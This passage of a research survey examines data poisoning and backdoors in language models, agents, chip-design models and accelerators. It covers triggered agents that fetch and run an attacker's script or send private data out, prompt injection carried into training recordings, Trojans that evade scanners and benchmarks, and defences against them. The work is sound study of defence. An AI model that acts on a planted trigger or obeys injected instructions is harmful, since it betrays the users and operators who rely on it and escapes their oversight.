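- **The clean data has to resemble the poison.** General instruction data in place of the clean number lists gave 0% German. In a separate experiment on harmful behaviour, however, general instructions had a weak effect.
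- **There has to be enough poison.** Alongside 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned ones did nothing, while 500 began to work.

Too much clean data can also reverse the gain, which the formula doesn't predict. With 500 poisoned examples, the attack's success fell towards zero once a batch contained fewer than one of them on average, but it did not fall this way with 1,500 examples at similar levels of dilution.

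These results come from fine-tuning small models, so they don't contradict the finding that clean data made little difference in pretraining. In the gibberish poison, the behaviour appeared openly after the trigger, and a web crawl already contains plenty of ordinary text for contrast. The practical risk is greater for a developer who buys or downloads a fine-tuning dataset and tests it separately. A model trained only on that dataset could seem harmless, but the backdoor would appear after the developer mixed in similar data from a trustworthy source.

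## The harm a poisoned model can do

The harm a poisoned model can do depends on what happens to its output. A chatbot only produces text, which does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it. An agent is a model connected to software that carries out its output, for example by running commands, changing files or sending email. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an agent can choose a destination for private data and send it there without human involvement. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds that a backdoor can affect how an agent plans and what it keeps in memory.

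The agent's permissions limit the damage. A backdoored model can't send anything out from a computer with no network connection, or delete files if the agent lacks permission to do so. But if many organisations use the same model, their agents could all fail at once, and an agent with access to the backups could damage those too. Up to August 2026, Matsuoka found no public record of an attack that combined all these steps.

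### False medical answers

In medicine, wrong text can hurt people even if no agent acts on it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public training dataset, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to pass on medical errors. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%. The increase is modest, but the errors needed no trigger, so they could reach any patient or doctor who asked about the affected subjects.

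The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that developers commonly use to test medical models, so a hospital could not have told from the scores that a model was poisoned.

Alber and colleagues proposed a filter that checks the model's answers instead of its training data. It compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The filter caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall (*R*), the share of harmful content that the filter catches, with precision (*P*), the share of flagged content that really is harmful:

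F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A recall of 0.919 and an F1 of 0.857 imply a precision of about 0.80, so roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. The method also needs a list of accepted facts to check against. Such lists exist for medicine, but not for the lines of code that belong in a program or the commands an agent should run.

### Flawed code

Coding assistants fall somewhere between answering and acting. A programmer may review the code, but a computer then runs it, perhaps for years.

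*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes backdoors that Mada put in five openly available models with between 8 and 117 billion weights. He fine-tuned the models to fix security flaws, and to add one harmless marker line whenever the code belonged to the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The trigger was a property of the whole file, so searching for a single word would not find it. Mada works for AISLE, a security company that sells protection against backdoored models.

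The five models added the line in all 613 tests on kernel code and in none of the 328 tests on other code. They also fixed the original flaw every time. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one GPU and cost about $30.

Most runs used 2,500 training examples, of which only 802 contained the extra line. Another 787 showed the same kinds of flaw in other programs and operating systems, where the fix did not include the line. These taught the models to distinguish Linux from similar code, much as clean examples tied a hidden behavior to its trigger in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

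The experiment assumes an attacker who controls the fine-tuning and then publishes the model, so it provides little evidence about text planted on the web. The 463 kernel tests that used files absent from the training data covered only four such files. The marker was also much easier to teach than a real vulnerability, which an attacker would want to be subtle and suited to each program. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether poisoned pretraining data can durably plant that kind of behaviour.

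Attackers may also be able to corrupt coding agents through the tasks developers test them on. Some experimental agents rewrite their own program and keep the versions that do best on a set of test tasks. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes poisoned tasks that encourage insecure code, such as code that doesn't check whether a user is allowed to see a record. The attack succeeded if the agent later wrote insecure code on an unrelated task. The researchers showed that this was feasible, but their results were mixed, and they dropped some kinds of flaw after unpromising early tests.

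A poisoned model that writes chip designs could do more lasting damage, because nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture.

### Harmful commands from poisoned web text

Hu and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor in agents, which mostly failed with small amounts of poison but worked with a larger amount. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned (about 100 million tokens, or half a million short documents). The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command that fetches a script from the attacker's server and executes it. The attacker could change the script at any time, and so could use the same backdoor to steal files and later to delete them.

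All later training used clean data. The researchers fine-tuned the models on more than 140,000 examples of general questions and terminal tasks, then on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers about safety. Finally, they trained the models by having them attempt 200 terminal tasks whose results a program could check.

The researchers tested two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a chat message or a log file. The other was a particular company's name in a file path. Such paths already exist on that company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant anything after training. The backdoor responded as often to paths absent from the poisoned documents as to paths in them.

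The table shows how often the finished agents produced the harmful command, averaged over three training runs.

| Weights | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Natural trigger, single attempt | Planted string, at least once in 32 attempts | Planted string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

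Individual runs varied a lot. With the natural trigger, the three models with 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24% to 84% over 32 attempts.

Hu and colleagues emphasise the results over 32 attempts because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But repeated attempts help less than the single-attempt rates suggest. If the planted string had worked 1.8% of the time on every request, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would have been

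1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The measured figure was 10.5%, so the backdoor must have worked repeatedly on a few requests and hardly ever on the rest.

The natural trigger probably looks stronger than it is, because the two triggers came with different requests. The company's name appeared in requests to set up software, where fetching and running a script is normal. The rare string appeared with unrelated requests, such as listing files, and the researchers deliberately left out requests to install or download anything.

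Poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts without a trigger, and models trained on clean data never produced it. However, the reported checks don't include the setup requests with the company's name removed, so it is unclear how much the backdoor depended on the name and how much on the type of request.

Standard tests showed no loss of ability. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they got the first word of a terminal command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%.

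The agents were weak by current standards, and each test required only one reply. The researchers searched the replies for the harmful command but didn't run it. Another model judged that 98.5% of the commands produced with the natural trigger would have worked.

Placing half a million documents would also take a lot of work. If 0.13% of attempted web comments reach a training set, as Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to attempt about 385 million comments. Someone with their own websites or code repositories might get text into the training set more efficiently.

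### Why a stated rule worked better than examples

The format of the poisoned documents made a large difference. In one version, each document was a sample conversation in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the harmful command. In the other, ordinary prose stated the rule as a fact, for example in a manual page or a note about a software change. In the largest model, with the natural trigger, the prose version succeeded on 92.7% of requests and the conversation version succeeded on 3.2%. With the planted string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

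Hu and colleagues suggest that poisoned conversations teach a model a way of replying, which the many clean conversations in post-training then overwrite. Poisoned prose teaches it something closer to a belief about what a situation requires. Post-training teaches the model to use a terminal but never contradicts that belief, so the model can still act on it.

In the largest models, the natural trigger worked on 30% of requests right after pretraining and on 92% once the models had learned to follow instructions in a chat. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

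The comparison wasn't entirely even, though. The sample conversations used 32 chat formats but not the finished agent's, because an outside attacker wouldn't know it, and that mismatch may explain some of the gap. The prose documents also came in 50 styles, compared with only 20 for the conversations, and the extra variety may have helped the rule carry over to new situations.

Prose is also harder to filter out because it looks like ordinary technical writing. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rephrase the text, most plain claims survived. A stated rule might survive too, but only if the model kept the attacker's exact address.

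### What a small amount of poison achieved

With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on at most 1.4% of requests. That result came from the agent with 4 billion weights, at a poison rate of 0.0005%, with the planted string as the trigger. The agent never produced the command on the same requests without the string. The success rate per attempt was 0.07%, so an agent that met the trigger 1,000 times would run the command less than once on average.

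In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a similar amount of text made a pretrained model useless whenever the trigger appeared, but here it gave an attacker only a very unreliable way to gain access to a computer.

### Poison in an agent's training examples

Someone who can tamper with post-training needs far fewer examples. Developers often record each step a strong model, the teacher, takes to carry out tasks, then fine-tune a cheaper model on the recordings. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to attack this process. An attacker could supply poisoned recordings, publish a model that already has a backdoor, or tamper with the websites and tools the teacher uses. In each case, the aim was to make the finished agent send private information to the attacker's server.

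Poisoned recordings worked only above a sharp threshold. The researchers trained a customer-service agent with 7 billion weights on about 4,000 clean examples. Adding 40 poisoned examples had no effect, and adding 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, but adding 100 raised it to 97%. For an agent that browses the web, 454 poisoned examples among about 45,000 gave a success rate of 99%. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as the clean agents.

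Natural-looking triggers were easier to teach here too. At a poison rate of 5%, hidden text that resembled a normal part of a web page set off the backdoor in 98.2% of tests, while a random-looking string of the same length did so in 8.4%. The tasks were the same in both cases, so this is better evidence for the advantage of natural triggers than the comparison by Hu and colleagues.

Further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoors. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in customer service and 100% of the time on the web. By contrast, clean fine-tuning nearly erased the backdoor in the Llama experiment. The results may differ because Boisvert and colleagues started with heavily poisoned models, at poison rates of 50% and 25%.

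An attacker can use indirect prompt injection to poison training data without editing the dataset directly. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or tool output that the teacher model reads. If the teacher obeys it, the harmful step goes into the recordings used to train the student model, which learns to do the same.

In the web experiment, two more models screened the recordings, one by describing the goal of each recording and the other by judging its quality. Even so, 1,242 poisoned examples ended up in a dataset of about 54,000. After fine-tuning, the student obeyed the hidden instruction in 92% of web tests, up from 41%, and in 100% of customer-service tests, up from 17%.

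The attacker still has to place the same instruction where the finished agent will read it, so this attack makes the agent more vulnerable to prompt injection but doesn't replace prompt injection. Fine-tuning on clean recordings might also have made the student more or less obedient, but the comparison doesn't include a student trained that way.

Two groups at Microsoft addressed similar risks in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned post-training datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) covers attacks that edit a finished agent model's weights without further training. Changing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a backdoor. Such an edit leaves a more concentrated trace than poisoned data does, and Microsoft found that advanced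 AI agents could detect it.

An attacker who publishes a checkpoint has to keep the model good enough for people to want it. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes backdoors in coding models with 4 and 9 billion weights, tested in programs such as Claude Code and Codex that let a model work directly on a software project. Training on poisoned examples alone tended to make the models worse at normal work, so the method also includes a stage of reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 programming and terminal tasks. The researchers counted harmful tool calls separately from successful attacks, because a model can attempt the harmful action and get the details wrong.

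### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Experiments on model size seem to contradict each other. The table compares Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, Hu and colleagues' command backdoor with its natural trigger, the data theft in *Malice in Agentland*, and the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted.

| Planted behaviour | Weights | Poison given to larger models | Effect as models grew |
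|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion | Same number of documents | Little change |
| Harmful command after a trigger | 0.6 to 4 billion | Same number of tokens | Rose from 13.1% to 92.7% of requests |
| Data theft after a trigger | 3 to 32 billion | Same share of examples (5%) | Rose from 47% to 99.7% at 7 billion, then stayed level |
| Preference for a company | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Same share, so more tokens | Fell from 7.4 to 2.6 percentage points after post-training |

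The amount of poisoned data can't explain why preferences faded in larger models while the command backdoor grew stronger. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 million poisoned tokens. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, so at a poison rate of 0.1% their largest model trained on 20 times as much poisoned data as their smallest, yet it kept less of the bias.

The planted behaviours are a more likely reason, since ordinary post-training can correct a general bias but includes no examples with the trigger. The measurements also differed. Graf and colleagues tested which of two statements a model assigned the higher probability, while Hu and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, which also catches behaviour that a model shows only occasionally.

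Writing the poison as plain text didn't make the preferences last. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels that marked their texts as questions and answers, the bias before post-training was almost as strong as with labels. Post-training then removed almost all of it in the two largest models. But the texts still consisted of a question and a reply, so they weren't quite like the stated rules that worked for Hu and colleagues.

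The command backdoor's greater success in larger models may not be due to size alone. All three models trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest and 25 for the largest. In the runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, which trained larger models on more text, success did not rise steadily with size.

Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Skill may also matter, because an agent has to write a working command or call the right tool to do harm, while producing gibberish takes no skill. The larger models in *Malice in Agentland* were also better at their ordinary tasks. If so, planted actions would become more reliable as agents improve. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they couldn't afford to test this. They also don't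 know how well the backdoor would survive the extra stage of training on high-quality text that many developers now add after pretraining.

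## Attacks that combine hardware and training data

An attack can involve both hardware and training. Poisoned design examples can lead to a flawed chip. A malicious chip can complete a backdoor that does nothing in the model alone. Hardware faults during training can plant a backdoor even when the training data is clean. Researchers have studied all of these attacks, but there appears to be no public case of anyone using one against a real system.

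### Poisoned models that design chips

Engineers describe a chip's logic in code, often in a language called Verilog. They work from a written specification and test the code in simulation. Synthesis software then converts the code into a network of logic gates, and a factory builds the chip from the final layout. Language models can now write Verilog from a specification. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues, 2025) counted 21 papers from 2023 on such uses of AI and about 250 from 2025.

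Public Verilog code is scarce, so developers fine-tune general models on what they can find, including code from public repositories. This gives an attacker a route into the chip:

1. The attacker publishes design examples that pair a certain wording in the request with code containing a Trojan.
2. A developer collects the examples and fine-tunes a model on them.
3. An engineer happens to use that wording, and the model adds the Trojan to the code it writes.
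4. The code passes the engineer's tests, because the Trojan acts only in rare circumstances or doesn't affect the circuit's normal output.
5. The synthesis software turns the Trojan into gates along with everything else, and the factory builds it.

The wording in the request makes the model write the Trojan. The finished circuit may have its own trigger, such as a rare input value, that activates the Trojan.

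This attacker only has to contribute training data, unlike someone planting an ordinary hardware Trojan. Comparing the finished chip with its design files wouldn't reveal this attacker's Trojan, because the design files contain it too.

Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues carried out the first attack of this kind in *RTL-Breaker* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on Verilog code in which 4% to 5% of the examples for each targeted type of circuit were poisoned. When a prompt contained certain wording, the model wrote a memory that returned a wrong value at one address, and a buffer that silently dropped one particular value. In another case, it wrote a slower type of adder, which correctness tests would not catch because its sums were always right.

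Poisoning barely lowered the models' scores on a standard Verilog benchmark. In two of the cases, the poisoned model's score was 95% and 97% of the clean model's. But chip companies test designs much more thoroughly than a benchmark does, and Mankali and colleagues didn't run those later tests on their circuits. The faulty memory had only 256 addresses, so a test that read every address would have exposed it, and a real attacker would need a rarer condition to trigger the fault.

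In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a Trojan that passes every functional test. It leaves the circuit's output unchanged but copies the input into an extra register, from which the input might leak through a side channel. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on about 12,000 examples. When 1% of the examples (about 120) were poisoned, the model inserted the Trojan in 46% of triggered requests, and when 10% were poisoned, it did so in 97%. The Trojan was always the same short piece of code, which is probably easier to learn than one adapted to each design.

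### Blocking the trigger or retraining the model

Yang and colleagues also developed a defence for engineers who use someone else's model and can't retrain it. They assume that attackers will hide triggers in wording that doesn't affect what the circuit does, such as remarks about style or quality. A small extra model reduces each request to its functional requirements. The chip-design model then scores every possible next token twice, once for the full request and once for the reduced one, and the defence combines the scores:

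score = *s*_reduced + e^(−*βD*) · (*s*_full − *s*_reduced)

*D* is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores, and *β* sets how strict the defence is. If the extra wording barely changes the scores, *D* is near zero and the full request counts normally. If it changes them a lot, the model mostly follows the reduced request. The defence cut the average attack success rate from about 89% to 2.2% on one benchmark and 1.4% on another, without making the designs less accurate.

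Yang and colleagues proved that a trigger can shift the combined score by at most 1/(*βe*), however strong it is. The proof assumes that *D* is about as large as the shift, but *D* averages over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raised the score of just one token out of 100,000, *D* would be about 316 times smaller than the shift, and the limit would be 316 times higher. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger disguised as a functional requirement could also survive the reduction.

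In *RTLGuard*, Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026) tried to remove the backdoor from the model itself. Their defence is for a company that has downloaded a chip-design model of unknown history. The company doesn't know the trigger and can't see the poisoned data, but it has a few thousand trusted design examples.

The company first fine-tunes a small clean model, the teacher, on the trusted examples and then freezes it. The suspect model, the student, trains on trusted examples as well, with a loss that has three parts:

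L = L_code + 0.9 · L_output + 0.03 · L_internal

L_code is the usual next-token loss on the correct code. L_output measures how far the student's next-token probabilities differ from the teacher's. L_internal compares the two models' internal representations, after a learned conversion accounts for their different sizes. The student's original weights stay fixed, and training changes only a small set of added weights. Afterwards the company discards the teacher.

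The table shows the best result for each student in the main experiment. "Trojans" is the share of 100 triggered requests for which the model wrote a Trojan, and "correct" is the share of ordinary benchmark tasks it solved at the first attempt.

| Student | Teacher's weights | Trojans before | Trojans after | Correct before poisoning | Correct when poisoned | Correct after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
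| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7 billion | 91% | 16% | 32% | 19% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 3 billion | 94% | 18% | 42% | 18% | 44% |
| CodeV-R1 | 3 billion | 68% | 16% | 57% | 29% | 31% |
| Code Llama 13B | 3 billion | 93% | 18% | 36% | 21% | 40% |

A different way of adding the trainable weights lowered the first student's rate to 9%. Much of the improvement came from the trusted examples, though, since training on them without a teacher reduced the rate from 91% to 30%.

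The remaining Trojans are a serious problem for a chip company. If 16% of triggered requests produced a Trojan and the failures were independent, an engineer who made ten such requests would have a more than 80% chance of receiving at least one. Most of the remaining Trojans changed what the circuit does. The defence worked better against Trojans that leaked information, slowed the circuit or stopped it working.

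The attack was also unusually crude, with Trojans in 8,000 of the 10,000 examples used to poison each student. The poisoned models were so much worse at ordinary tasks that a buyer might have rejected them after a routine test, and CodeV-R1 never recovered its original ability. Rezakhani and colleagues report no Trojan rate for requests without the trigger, so it is unclear to what extent the models had learned a backdoor rather than learned to write Trojans whether or not the trigger was present. Another language model judged which designs contained Trojans. Manual checks agreed with its judgments more than 90% of the time, but with only 100 requests per test, differences of a few percentage points mean little.

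These results don't show which defence is better, because Yang and colleagues normally poisoned 5% of the examples and searched the output for one known Trojan, while Rezakhani and colleagues poisoned 80% and used many different Trojans. None of the three teams had a chip made from a poisoned design.

### A backdoor split between model and chip

Scanners for backdoored models look for signs that a trigger changes the model's answer. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) avoids these signs by moving the harmful step into the chip. The model recognises the trigger but still gives the right answer, which the chip then changes.

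The attacker chooses one to three neurons and edits their weights so that they produce unusually high values when the trigger, a small square in the image, is present. In the simplest version, a neuron in the first layer responds only to pixels inside the square. A tiny circuit in the chip monitors the neuron's output and needs to read only the sign bit or the eight exponent bits. When the value crosses a threshold, a second circuit raises the exponent of the score for the attacker's chosen class, so that the model predicts that class.

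Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers. With the malicious circuit included, it succeeded between 93% and 100% of the time. The same models without the circuit gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of triggered images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

Two scanners that examine a whole model didn't detect HAMLOCK, but they also missed an older backdoor that was entirely in the model. Two methods for spotting triggered inputs give a fairer comparison, because they detected the older backdoor almost perfectly in most tests but did no better than guessing against HAMLOCK. Further training on clean data didn't remove the attack either, because the model's answers were already correct and there were no errors to fix.

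In HAMLOCK, the attacker edits the model's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data, and needs only about 100 clean images. Amgain and colleagues tested ordinary data poisoning as an alternative and found that it didn't produce a clear enough signal in any single neuron. A circuit that monitored many neurons would be larger and easier to find.

The attacker also has to control the company that designs or makes the accelerator. Amgain and colleagues consider custom chips for small devices and leave out GPUs. In one version of the attack, the victim downloads a model that the attacker has altered and sends it to the dishonest manufacturer. In the other, the victim trains a clean model and the manufacturer alters it before installing it. The manufacturer could instead put the entire backdoor in the hardware, but that would require a bigger circuit.

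The HAMLOCK circuit added at most 0.1% to the accelerator's area. It added a negligible amount to power use in two of the three designs but 3.4% in the smallest. Amgain and colleagues argue that ordinary variation between chips would hide such differences, but they didn't test any method for detecting hardware Trojans. They worked out the circuit's size for an older 45-nanometre process and didn't manufacture it.

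In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on multi-model systems, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) argue that combining software and hardware attacks can reduce the access an attacker needs. In their example, a malicious prompt exploits a bug in a software library, making the library access memory so often that Rowhammer changes the model's weights. Poisoned chip-design models fit this argument well, but HAMLOCK requires more access than an ordinary backdoor in exchange for better concealment.

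### Hardware faults during training

A bit flip in a running model disappears when someone reloads the weights. During training, the program continues from the damaged weights and saves them in the next checkpoint. Further training may repair the damage, but not equally fast in every direction. Suppose a fault moves the weights a distance *d* from a minimum of the loss, in a direction where the curvature is λ. With simple gradient descent and a learning rate of η, the distance left after *k* steps is about

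*d* · (1 − ηλ)^*k*

If ηλ is 0.01, about 37% of the error remains after 100 steps. In a much flatter direction, where ηλ is 0.0001, 99% remains. A brief fault can therefore have a lasting effect if it changes the weights in directions that the clean data hardly constrains.

In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) describe what they believe was the first fault attack on training that could be exploited later without further faults. They interfered with the network's calculations during training and left the training data unchanged. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For a random half of the training images of a chosen digit, such as an 8, the attack forced between 10% and 100% of the ReLUs in one layer to output zero. The later layers learned to associate those zeros with an 8. The attack did not interfere with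 the other half of the images, so that the network would still learn to recognise real 8s.

After training, the attacker needs an input that produces the same zeros without any fault. For a fully connected first layer, this means finding an image *x* that satisfies

*w* · *x* + *b* ≤ 0

for every neuron that the attack had targeted, where *w* and *b* are that neuron's weights and bias. The attacker has to know these values, perhaps from a side channel. The solutions looked like noisy pictures of icons, and the network classified 60% to 100% of them as the chosen digit. Accuracy on real digits stayed between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% for a clean network.

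This fits Borza's comparison of hardware tampering with data poisoning, but Breier and colleagues simulated the faults in software, on a small network. A real attacker would have to time each fault to occur while the network was processing an image of the chosen digit, which would be harder on a GPU that processes many images at once.

*DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to larger image networks during fine-tuning. It replaced the equations with an optimisation that alters an ordinary photograph so slightly that it still looks normal to a person. The attack succeeded up to 98.3% of the time and reduced accuracy by at most 0.8% on average. Retraining the network on these altered pictures with their correct labels cut the success rate to about 5%, though a defender would first have to suspect this attack and produce the pictures.

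In *DeepVenom*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues describe a Rowhammer attack on a model while the victim is fine-tuning it. The attacker causes temporary errors in the weights held in memory, and these leave a lasting backdoor in the model.

No one appears to have used the recent GPU attacks in this way. In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues damaged classifiers that were already trained, and GPUBreach was also tested on trained models. *ROBBIN* (2026) uses Rowhammer to put backdoors into models already in use. The threat to GPU training is inferred from the access these attacks provide. It seems most plausible for small fine-tuning jobs on shared workstation cards, since there is no published Rowhammer attack on the high-bandwidth memory used in most large training runs.

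An attacker who gained administrator access through a GPU could edit the training files or a saved checkpoint without needing carefully timed faults, although hashes stored elsewhere would reveal the change. They could leave the files intact by changing the data after the program had loaded it into memory, or by changing the weights during training. The developer could then verify every document in the dataset and still end up with a backdoored model.

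## Whether attackers have moved from hardware to data

Someone who wants to steal, break or steer an AI system will usually choose an attack that suits their access and how long they can wait. The table compares four options. The costs are rough because researchers usually report computing time and success rates, and rarely report what an attack would cost a criminal.

| | GPU memory attack | Hardware Trojan | Web poisoning | Poisoned checkpoint |
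|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Permission to run a program on a machine with a vulnerable card | A role in designing or making the chip | The ability to publish text or buy web domains | An account on a model hub |
| Cost | Expert work and up to several days of hammering | Probably high, with no public figure | At most $60 a year for 0.01% of one image dataset, at 2023 prices | About $30 of computing in one experiment |
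| Delay | Minutes to days | Until the chip is designed, made and sold | Often months, until developers collect the text, train on it and release the model | Hours of training, then a wait for downloads |
| Precision | High, once the attacker has administrator access | High, but fixed in the design | Low, since the attacker can't tell what the model will learn | High, since the attacker can test the model first |
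| Reach | One machine | Every chip made from the altered design | Every model trained on the poisoned text | Everyone who uses the checkpoint or a model derived from it |
| Persistence | Until someone reloads the weights, or longer if the attacker keeps access | The life of the chip | The life of the model, unless later training erases it | The life of the model, unless later training erases it |
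| Repair | Reload the model and secure the machine | Replace the chips | Remove the text and possibly retrain | Switch to a clean checkpoint and repeat any fine-tuning |

Data poisoning appeals to attackers mainly because they don't have to break in. Conventional cyber operations usually require access to a protected system, and propaganda has to reach people directly. Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer* that poisoning requires neither, because developers collect the text that attackers plant and users encounter only its effects. Many models train on the same web crawls, so one campaign could reach several developers. Defence and intelligence agencies also fine-tune public models, which could carry the poison into classified systems that the attacker couldn't enter.

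But an attacker who stays outside has little control. Someone who poisons web text doesn't know whether a developer collected it, whether it passed the filters or whether the model learned from it. They may have to wait months for the finished model, and by then it is too late to correct a mistake. The result also depends on chance. In the SilentCall experiments, the same poisoned data gave very different results near the threshold.

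An attacker with a program on the victim's machine can see at once whether a bit has flipped, and try again. If each attempt has a one in five chance of working, an attacker who can try once a day will need five days on average, while one who has to wait six months for each new model will need two and a half years.

A poisoned checkpoint avoids most of these problems, since the attacker controls training and can test the result. The difficulty is persuading the right people to download the checkpoint.

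### Ordinary break-ins

A third option for attackers is to break into the software around the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) argues that this is often more practical than the mathematical attacks researchers study. Many of those attacks require computing gradients of the victim's model, but an intruder can get a similar result by editing the weights or changing the step that rescales input data before the model receives it.

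Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, note that their comparison assumes the attacker already has access. Gaining that access may take more resources than any other part of the attack. Their argument is also weaker against attacks that plant text on the web, which require neither gradients nor a break-in. It is strongest against the idea that someone already inside a company would bother to design subtle poison.

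Some of the best-documented real attacks on AI developers are ordinary software attacks. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public software index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. Some developers' installation tools fetched the false package, which stole user names, system settings and files. Malicious model files on Hugging Face work in a similar way, and Smith and Ingram report that researchers were still finding new ones in early 2025, a year after the discovery of the first hundred or so. The attackers wanted control of developers' computers or the data on them, and did not tamper with chips or training data.

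Smith and Ingram write that attackers are shifting from conventional goals, such as gaining higher privileges on a network, to manipulating what AI systems produce. This is a claim about goals, and an attacker could pursue the new goal through hardware, software or data. They support the claim mainly with academic papers and demonstrations of what is possible, and they don't count attacks over time.

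### Why a state might choose poisoning

Hershkovitz wrote the primer for the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli research institute, with support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry. He considers states the most capable of poisoning training data. They can wait for years, recruit an insider or pay a contractor, and they often want to be able to deny involvement. A state could plant a backdoor long before it is needed and trigger it in a crisis.

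He also argues that an attack might not have to work, because commanders who merely suspect that someone has poisoned their AI tools may overrule the tools or stop using them. A state could then gain from a campaign even if its text never got past a developer's filters.

These are plausible reasons for a state to try poisoning, but they don't show that it would prefer data to hardware. Developers replace their models often, so a backdoor planted for a future crisis may be gone when the crisis comes, whereas a hardware Trojan would stay in the chip whichever model ran on it. States are also better placed than most attackers to plant a Trojan, since they may be able to pressure a chip company.

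Hershkovitz's evidence that states already poison training data is thin. He writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and firms aligned with states, but the works he cites are academic, including BadNets, which was a laboratory demonstration. One of his examples of a state working with criminals is NotPetya, a destructive malware attack that didn't involve training data.

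He also points out that poisoning is cheap enough for hobbyists and activists. Some of the clearest recent attempts came from them.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Researchers staged two of the four cases that the primer presents as real-world poisoning. One is the work by Carlini and colleagues on expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots. The other is a controlled experiment from 2018, which used a research dataset and simple regression models to predict doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. Poisoned training data changed the predicted doses for three quarters of patients by 93% on average, and for a tenth of patients by 359%.

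The other two cases, Tay and the Pravda network, did happen in public. The table adds three more.

| Case | Was training data the target? | Did anyone show that a model had changed? | Does retrieval explain the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Yes, if Tay learned from users' messages | Its output changed, but Microsoft didn't explain how | Unlikely |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | No, the company alleges tampering with code | No | No |
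| Pravda network | Probably, along with search results | No | Probably, for most of it |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Yes | No | There is no known effect to explain |
| Reddit poisoning group, 2026 | Yes, according to its aims | No | Yes |

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and designed it to pick up conversational habits from young users. A group coordinated to send it racist and inflammatory messages. Within 16 hours Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability but never said what the vulnerability was, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned and how much it was simply repeating. Tay may be the nearest thing to a proven case of public poisoning, but it happened ten years ago, so it can't show whether attackers have recently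 shifted to data.

In August 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. Posts on Chinese social media described an attack on 8,000 GPUs that had cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and denied any effect on its large models or commercial projects (Rogelberg 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*).

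ByteDance sued a former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company alleges that he tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). If the allegation is true, an insider sabotaged training without poisoning the data or attacking the chips.

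### The Pravda network

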